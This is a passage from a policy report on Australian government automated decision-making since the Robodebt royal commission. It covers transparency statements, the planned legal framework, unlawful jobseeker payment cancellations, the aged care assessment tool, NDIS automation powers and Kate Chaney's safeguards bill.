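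Moynihan's argument is a convincing warning about automation, but it does not justify rules that cover only AI. He recommends establishing a legal basis first, running a pilot and having someone review automatic penalties, which would also be good advice for a scheme run on a spreadsheet. Robodebt better supports rules based on how a decision affects people than rules based on the kind of software used.

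### Carney's thought experiment

In a 2026 article, Carney imagined two future welfare schemes and asked whether the reforms made since the royal commission would stop them after launch. One has all of Robodebt's features except its illegality. The other uses advanced machine learning or a large language model and is just as attractive to politicians. He asked whether people could discover the flaw and get their own cases reviewed, whether a successful review would help everyone else, and whether the government would then fix the scheme.

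He found that discovery would be difficult. A privacy law change that starts on 10 December 2026 may require agencies to disclose that they use automated decision-making, but not how it works. Cabinet documents remain exempt from freedom of information requests, and other requests depend on someone suspecting there is something to ask about.

Carney is more positive about individual review. The new Administrative Review Tribunal can reconsider a welfare decision in full, and he thinks the reforms have stopped the government from hiding adverse rulings. But few people seek this kind of review. He calculates that only about one in 2,000 Robodebt decisions, or roughly 400 of 794,000 debts, reached external review.

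The tribunal's leaders can now refer a systemic problem to ministers, department heads or an advisory council, and the department must report within three months on what it has done. The tribunal identified its first such problem quickly, but the council declined to hold an inquiry. A department may still leave a known flaw uncorrected. Carney points to Britain, where the government refused to change how its Universal Credit benefit treated irregular earnings, partly because rebuilding the system would cost too much.

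He calls the overall result "worrying". His first scheme is a deliberately hard case, because he removed the fault that brought Robodebt down. The courts could still stop an unlawful scheme, although Robodebt ran for more than three years before they stopped it.

### What transparency statements disclose

Transparency statements are the part of the DTA policy most likely to help someone discover a flawed system. The DTA's *Standard for AI transparency statements* requires agencies to describe their general types of AI use, any significant effects on the public and their safeguards. It does not require them to list individual systems.

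Compliance has been uneven. In the second half of 2025, Weatherall and colleagues collected 110 statements but could not find one for 30 bodies that the policy might cover. Fourteen of the statements did not address human oversight, including seven from bodies that used AI. Another 19 repeated or paraphrased the DTA's standard without adding anything substantive. The researchers recommended requiring agencies to disclose whether AI makes any decisions without human involvement, which the current standard does not expressly require.

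The statements are short but hard to read. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied 101 of them and found a median length of 498 words and a reading level suited to university students. Every statement discussed compliance with rules, but only 41 per cent defined AI. The DTA now keeps a central list of links to the statements but does not validate what agencies write, according to its *Australian Government AI transparency statements* page.

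Researchers at the Australian National University built a tracker that checks the statements daily and records changes in their wording. ANU Cybernetics' *Timeline* shows that some statements have become more informative. The Australian Law Reform Commission now names the legal research tools it is testing and rules out using AI for legal reasoning. The communications regulator added a section on decision-making, in which it promised that AI will not make final decisions without human involvement. But the section's examples are about developing and testing software, so readers cannot tell which regulatory decisions AI might influence.

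Other revisions removed information. Austrade, the government's trade promotion agency, used to mention machine-learning models that searched trade data for export opportunities, and it listed support for human decisions among its uses of AI. Its revised statement omits both, so readers cannot tell whether Austrade still uses the models.

Even if the policy had covered Robodebt, Human Services could have published an acceptable statement that revealed little about the scheme and left out income averaging. The department could have reported that it used automation in compliance work that significantly affected the public. After early 2017, it could also have truthfully reported that staff were involved, because they were involved before the system calculated a debt from averaged income.

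## How government has automated decisions since the royal commission

Australia has no general law on how its government may automate decisions, more than three years after the royal commission urged it to consider one. Since then, Parliament has authorised more automation in disability insurance, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman has criticised automated systems for unemployment payments and aged care. Critics have compared all three with Robodebt. The comparison fits unemployment payments best, because the government unlawfully cut off people's income there.

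### The promised legal framework

The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on automated decision-making (ADM) from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. It had found 46 instances of legislation that authorised ADM, some with safeguards and some without. One provision, in force since 2001, lets the head of the welfare department arrange for computer programs to make decisions. Robodebt began 14 years after Parliament allowed this automation in social security. That permission did not make income averaging lawful, so a new law that only authorised automation more consistently would not prevent a repeat.

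The department acknowledged the problem in its list of risks, which includes algorithms that "misrepresent, oversimplify, or misunderstand the law". It also warned that a program could apply fixed criteria to decisions that depend on a person's circumstances, and that staff could lose the skills to make those decisions themselves.

*Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), published in August, summarises an Attorney-General's Department consultation that included 41 submissions, 20 survey responses and eight roundtables. In the survey, 18 people thought it very important that they could ask for a review of an automated decision, and 17 thought it very important that a human could fix an error. Ten wanted stricter rules for computers than for human decision-makers, eight wanted the same rules and nobody wanted looser ones. The 20 volunteers who answered the survey cannot represent the country,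 but the submissions and roundtables produced similar requests for clear explanations, human intervention and review. The department was still only "considering the development" of a framework when it published the summary.

A Senate committee on adopting AI also made 13 recommendations in its November 2024 final report, two of which concerned ADM. The government responded to them in April 2026. By then the Attorney-General's Department was developing the framework, which the Australian Government (2026) said would be "technology-neutral". It would cover simple programs as well as AI, including systems like Robodebt that the Digital Transformation Agency's AI policy would not have covered. The government repeated that it had accepted Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2, but gave no date for legislation and no plan for a body to audit ADM.

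In July 2026, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported a new effort under the Attorney-General. Her department was still consulting two months later.

### What agencies must disclose

One related reform has become law. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must list in their privacy policies the kinds of substantially automated decisions they make that affect people's rights or interests, and the kinds of personal information they use in those decisions. Under such a rule, Human Services might have had to disclose that it used tax records to raise debts, but not that it divided annual income evenly among fortnights.

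People still have no general right to an explanation of how a program reached a decision about them. The Attorney-General's Department proposed such a right in its 2022 review of the Privacy Act, and the Australian Government is considering it as part of its work on automated decision-making.

Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) cites findings that at least 23 agencies used automated decision-making but only four explicitly said so on their websites. If the count is right, most of these agencies fall short of a basic part of Recommendation 17.1, and they could fix this without a new law.

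### Penalties for jobseekers

People on unemployment payments usually have to look for work or take part in other activities. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, those who do not can have their payments suspended, reduced or cancelled. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) administers the framework through a computer system.

After the Robodebt scandal, Parliament required agencies to consider a jobseeker's circumstances before cutting off payments. Shepparton News reported an Ombudsman's finding that the government unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments between April 2022 and July 2024 without doing this. Many recipients had to make great efforts to recover their money, including producing detailed historical documents.

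The Commonwealth Ombudsman described the failure as "when the law is changed but the system isn't". Its report, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, also records 45 automated cancellations under a separate power, which applies when someone does not reconnect with employment services within four weeks. DEWR paused that power in September 2024.

In March 2025 DEWR paused several other penalties because of legal and operational failures affecting more than 10,000 people, according to the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS 2025), which represents welfare organisations. That August, after the first of two Ombudsman's reports and a review by the consultancy Deloitte, ACOSS said hundreds of thousands of people were still having payments suspended each quarter. The department had mostly paused cancellations rather than suspensions, which stop payments temporarily.

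Two penalties resumed on 26 October 2026, according to DEWR's *Assuring integrity Targeted Compliance Framework*. One is the four-week cancellation used in the 45 automated cases, and the other suspends payments to people who refuse work. DEWR expects to resume the remaining penalties in early 2027. It has begun inviting people who may have lost money through unlawful cancellations to claim compensation.

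The department's head, Simon Duggan, defended the restart as part of returning the system to lawful operation. He said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that the restart depended on system testing, software changes and better guidance for decision-makers. For the penalties still on hold, the government has promised to involve humans in key parts of the process and to use discretion properly where the law requires it.

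Welfare groups complain that the government has not shown how it fixed the unlawful decisions, according to Brookes (2026) in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*. The Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) reports that members of DEWR's own reference group also object, and that there were more than 80,000 cancellations under the resumed rules in the year before the pause. The centre's *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) adds that these cancellations can happen without human oversight. Duggan's promise of human involvement concerned the penalties still on hold, so it does not address this claim.

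DEWR also restarted the penalties before finishing the Digital Protections Framework, a set of rules for technology in employment services that a 2022 Act called for. The Ombudsman had to recommend that the head of DEWR comply with the Act. The department consulted on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses when the penalties returned. By then the system had run for years without the required rules, so the requirement had done little.

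In both Robodebt and the jobseeker system, the government used automation to take income from people on benefits without proper legal grounds, and left many of them to prove they were entitled to it. But the 964 unlawful cancellations in the jobseeker system are far fewer than the about 433,000 people with unlawful Robodebt debts, even if the jobseeker total turns out to be higher. The causes also differ. Robodebt's officials adopted a rule despite legal warnings, while DEWR failed to update its system and processes when the law changed. DEWR staff briefed the Ombudsman in November 2024 about cancellations that might be unlawful, whereas the departments behind Robodebt had deceived that office.

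### Aged care assessments

Since November 2025, a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much government support older people receive at home. An assessor visits the person and enters the answers, and an algorithm turns them into a funding level that the assessor cannot change.

On 26 October 2026 the Ombudsman found that the health department had administered the aged-care assessment system unreasonably. *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that assessors could not replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. A month later a Senate committee called for a change in the law to let assessors replace such results. The committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026).

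One complaint shows how a wrong result could affect someone. In the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the partner of a person with a brain tumour writes that a reassessment left too little money for the physiotherapy that helps them walk. The petition also claims that officials warned the minister three days before the launch that assessors would have no power to override the tool. This is one family's account from a campaign, but it describes the kind of case where an assessor's judgement would help.

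In response, the government plans a new review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, objects that it will cover only "clearly incorrect" results, The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports. That test is narrow for a tool that measures need, because a funding level can be too low for someone's condition without containing an obvious mistake, and an experienced assessor may be the only person able to notice.

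Like Robodebt's officers, aged care assessors take part in the process but have no authority over the result, whatever they see in a person's home. However, the Ombudsman reportedly found unreasonable administration rather than illegality. The tool also sets future support, whereas Robodebt invented past debts, although an older person who goes without care may suffer more than someone with a debt. Outside scrutiny worked better this time, as the Ombudsman criticised the tool within a year of its launch. In 2017, the same office had concluded that Robodebt's rules accurately reflected the law.

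### Disability insurance

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities, at a cost of more than $50 billion a year. A law to slow its growth and reduce fraud passed the Senate on 18 August 2026 and the House of Representatives the next day, and received royal assent on 20 August (Weisenberger, 2026, *Robodebt encore?*). Among many other changes, the law allows a computer program to make some decisions that involve discretion or judgement.

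Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) sets out how this works:

1. The chief executive of the agency that runs the NDIS arranges in writing for a program to act under a provision approved for automation. Nobody else in the agency can do this.
2. If the decision involves judgement, the chief executive must also issue written rules, listing particular circumstances and the outcome that must always follow from each. The circumstances must be objective enough for a computer to identify.
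3. The agency publishes the proposed rules seven days before the chief executive makes them, and they then go on a public register.
4. The program decides cases that fit the rules and sends the others to a human.
5. If the program gets a decision wrong, the chief executive can replace it and backdate the correction.

For example, a program might approve a claim for cheap equipment if the item is on an approved list and fits the person's plan. The Australian Government's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes the power as covering "some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments".

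This description fits the four provisions that Parliament initially approved for automation. Three concern claims, payments and maximum prices. The fourth concerns the contents of existing support plans, where the government intends to automate the grouping of supports. But the minister can add others through an instrument that Parliament may disallow. Officials are considering automated checks of applicants' age and residency. They have not decided how far to automate a new planning system due to start in April 2027, but they expect computers to at least help staff with complex calculations.

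In an article published by UTS (2026) that June, Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, and Sarah Sacher warned that the bill could lead to "the next Robodebt disaster". They accepted that a computer is better at routine calculations, but they objected to automating decisions that have no single right answer, under rules that the law leaves the chief executive to set.

The government replies that a program will handle only the objective part of such decisions. This is a weaker protection than it seems, because an objective rule can still be wrong. Robodebt's central rule would have met this standard, since dividing someone's annual income by 26 is objective and a computer can do it without error.

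Another safeguard addresses Robodebt's main fault more directly by requiring the chief executive to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program does only what the chief executive could validly do. The Parliament of Australia memorandum suggests testing, audits and legal advice on the program's rules. Income averaging would have failed an honest check of this kind. The ten proposed AI guardrails did not specifically require such a check.

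But the program's decisions do not become invalid just because the chief executive neglects this duty. The government says the agency processes about 660,000 claims a day, and argues that doubt about their validity could interrupt people's support. People can still go to court, and a decision that the NDIS Act does not permit may be invalid. The clause therefore does not legalise a scheme like Robodebt, but it removes one incentive to do the checks properly.

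According to the law's memorandum, an automated decision counts as the chief executive's own, and existing rights to internal review and appeal continue. The chief executive's power to replace a wrong decision is in addition to those rights. Santow and Sacher's claim that the law removed regular internal review of automated decisions therefore goes too far, as does Weisenberger's claim that it removed the right of appeal.

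Debt recovery is the part of the law closest in subject to Robodebt. Participants who claim payments must keep specified records for three years and may have to repay the money if they cannot produce them. As in Robodebt, the person has to supply the evidence. But Parliament has written this duty into law in advance, whereas Robodebt's victims had no warning that they should keep their payslips for years.

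The Senate also added protections that Robodebt's victims lacked. The agency must tell people that a debt exists and why, give participants 28 days to respond, and then explain any decision to recover the money, according to the Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). People who did not keep a record in the required form can offer other evidence. Debt recovery is not among the four areas initially approved for automation.

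The NDIS law is better designed on paper than Robodebt, but it is too new to have a record of errors. The agency must report the kinds of automated decisions it found to be wrong, but only for reporting years that begin after the law took effect. Australian agencies report from July to June, so the first compulsory report will cover the year starting in July 2027.

### How typical these cases are

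Like Robodebt, these three systems are a poor guide to how often government automation fails, because they became well known only through complaints, the Ombudsman's investigations and campaigns. Some failures also go unnoticed, especially where agencies do not disclose that they use ADM.

The available numbers do not give an error rate either, because the 964 unlawful cancellations and the Antipoverty Centre's figure of 80,000 a year cover different periods and may cover different penalties. But the cases show that a known weakness of Robodebt, that staff could not correct a computer's result, reappeared in a major program two years after the royal commission reported.

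### Kate Chaney's bill

On 7 September 2026 Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, which would set one standard for the whole federal government. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) presents it as a way to prevent another Robodebt. Agencies would have to:

- tell people when automation has determined an outcome;
- give humans oversight of high-risk decisions and the power to override them;
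- offer a fast and genuine review;
- list their automated systems on a public register overseen by the Ombudsman.

The duties on notice and review meet much of Recommendation 17.1, and the Ombudsman's role addresses Recommendation 17.2, which called for an outside body. The power to override results would also help in aged care, where assessors lack it. It would have done less to stop Robodebt, because an officer who believed that averaging was lawful would have had no reason to override the result.

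Chaney says more than 80 per cent of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with government using automated systems to make decisions about them. She surveyed more than 760 people in her electorate, so the result may not hold nationally. Groups representing older people and people with disabilities also want stronger safeguards. Patricia Sparrow of Council on the Ageing told The Medical Republic that government should not use these systems today while "promising to work out the rules tomorrow".

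The bill has little chance of becoming law. The governing Labor Party has a majority in the House of Representatives. Kate Chaney MP said Labor is unlikely to support the bill because the government is preparing its own safeguards. A spokesperson for Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said that more consultation would make the framework "appropriate, effective, and durable".

Caution is reasonable because a single law would have to work with dozens of existing provisions, for decisions as different as an airport identity check and a disability support plan. But the government has been less cautious about automation itself. It launched the aged care tool, obtained new powers for the NDIS and restarted jobseeker penalties before completing the framework that would govern all three.
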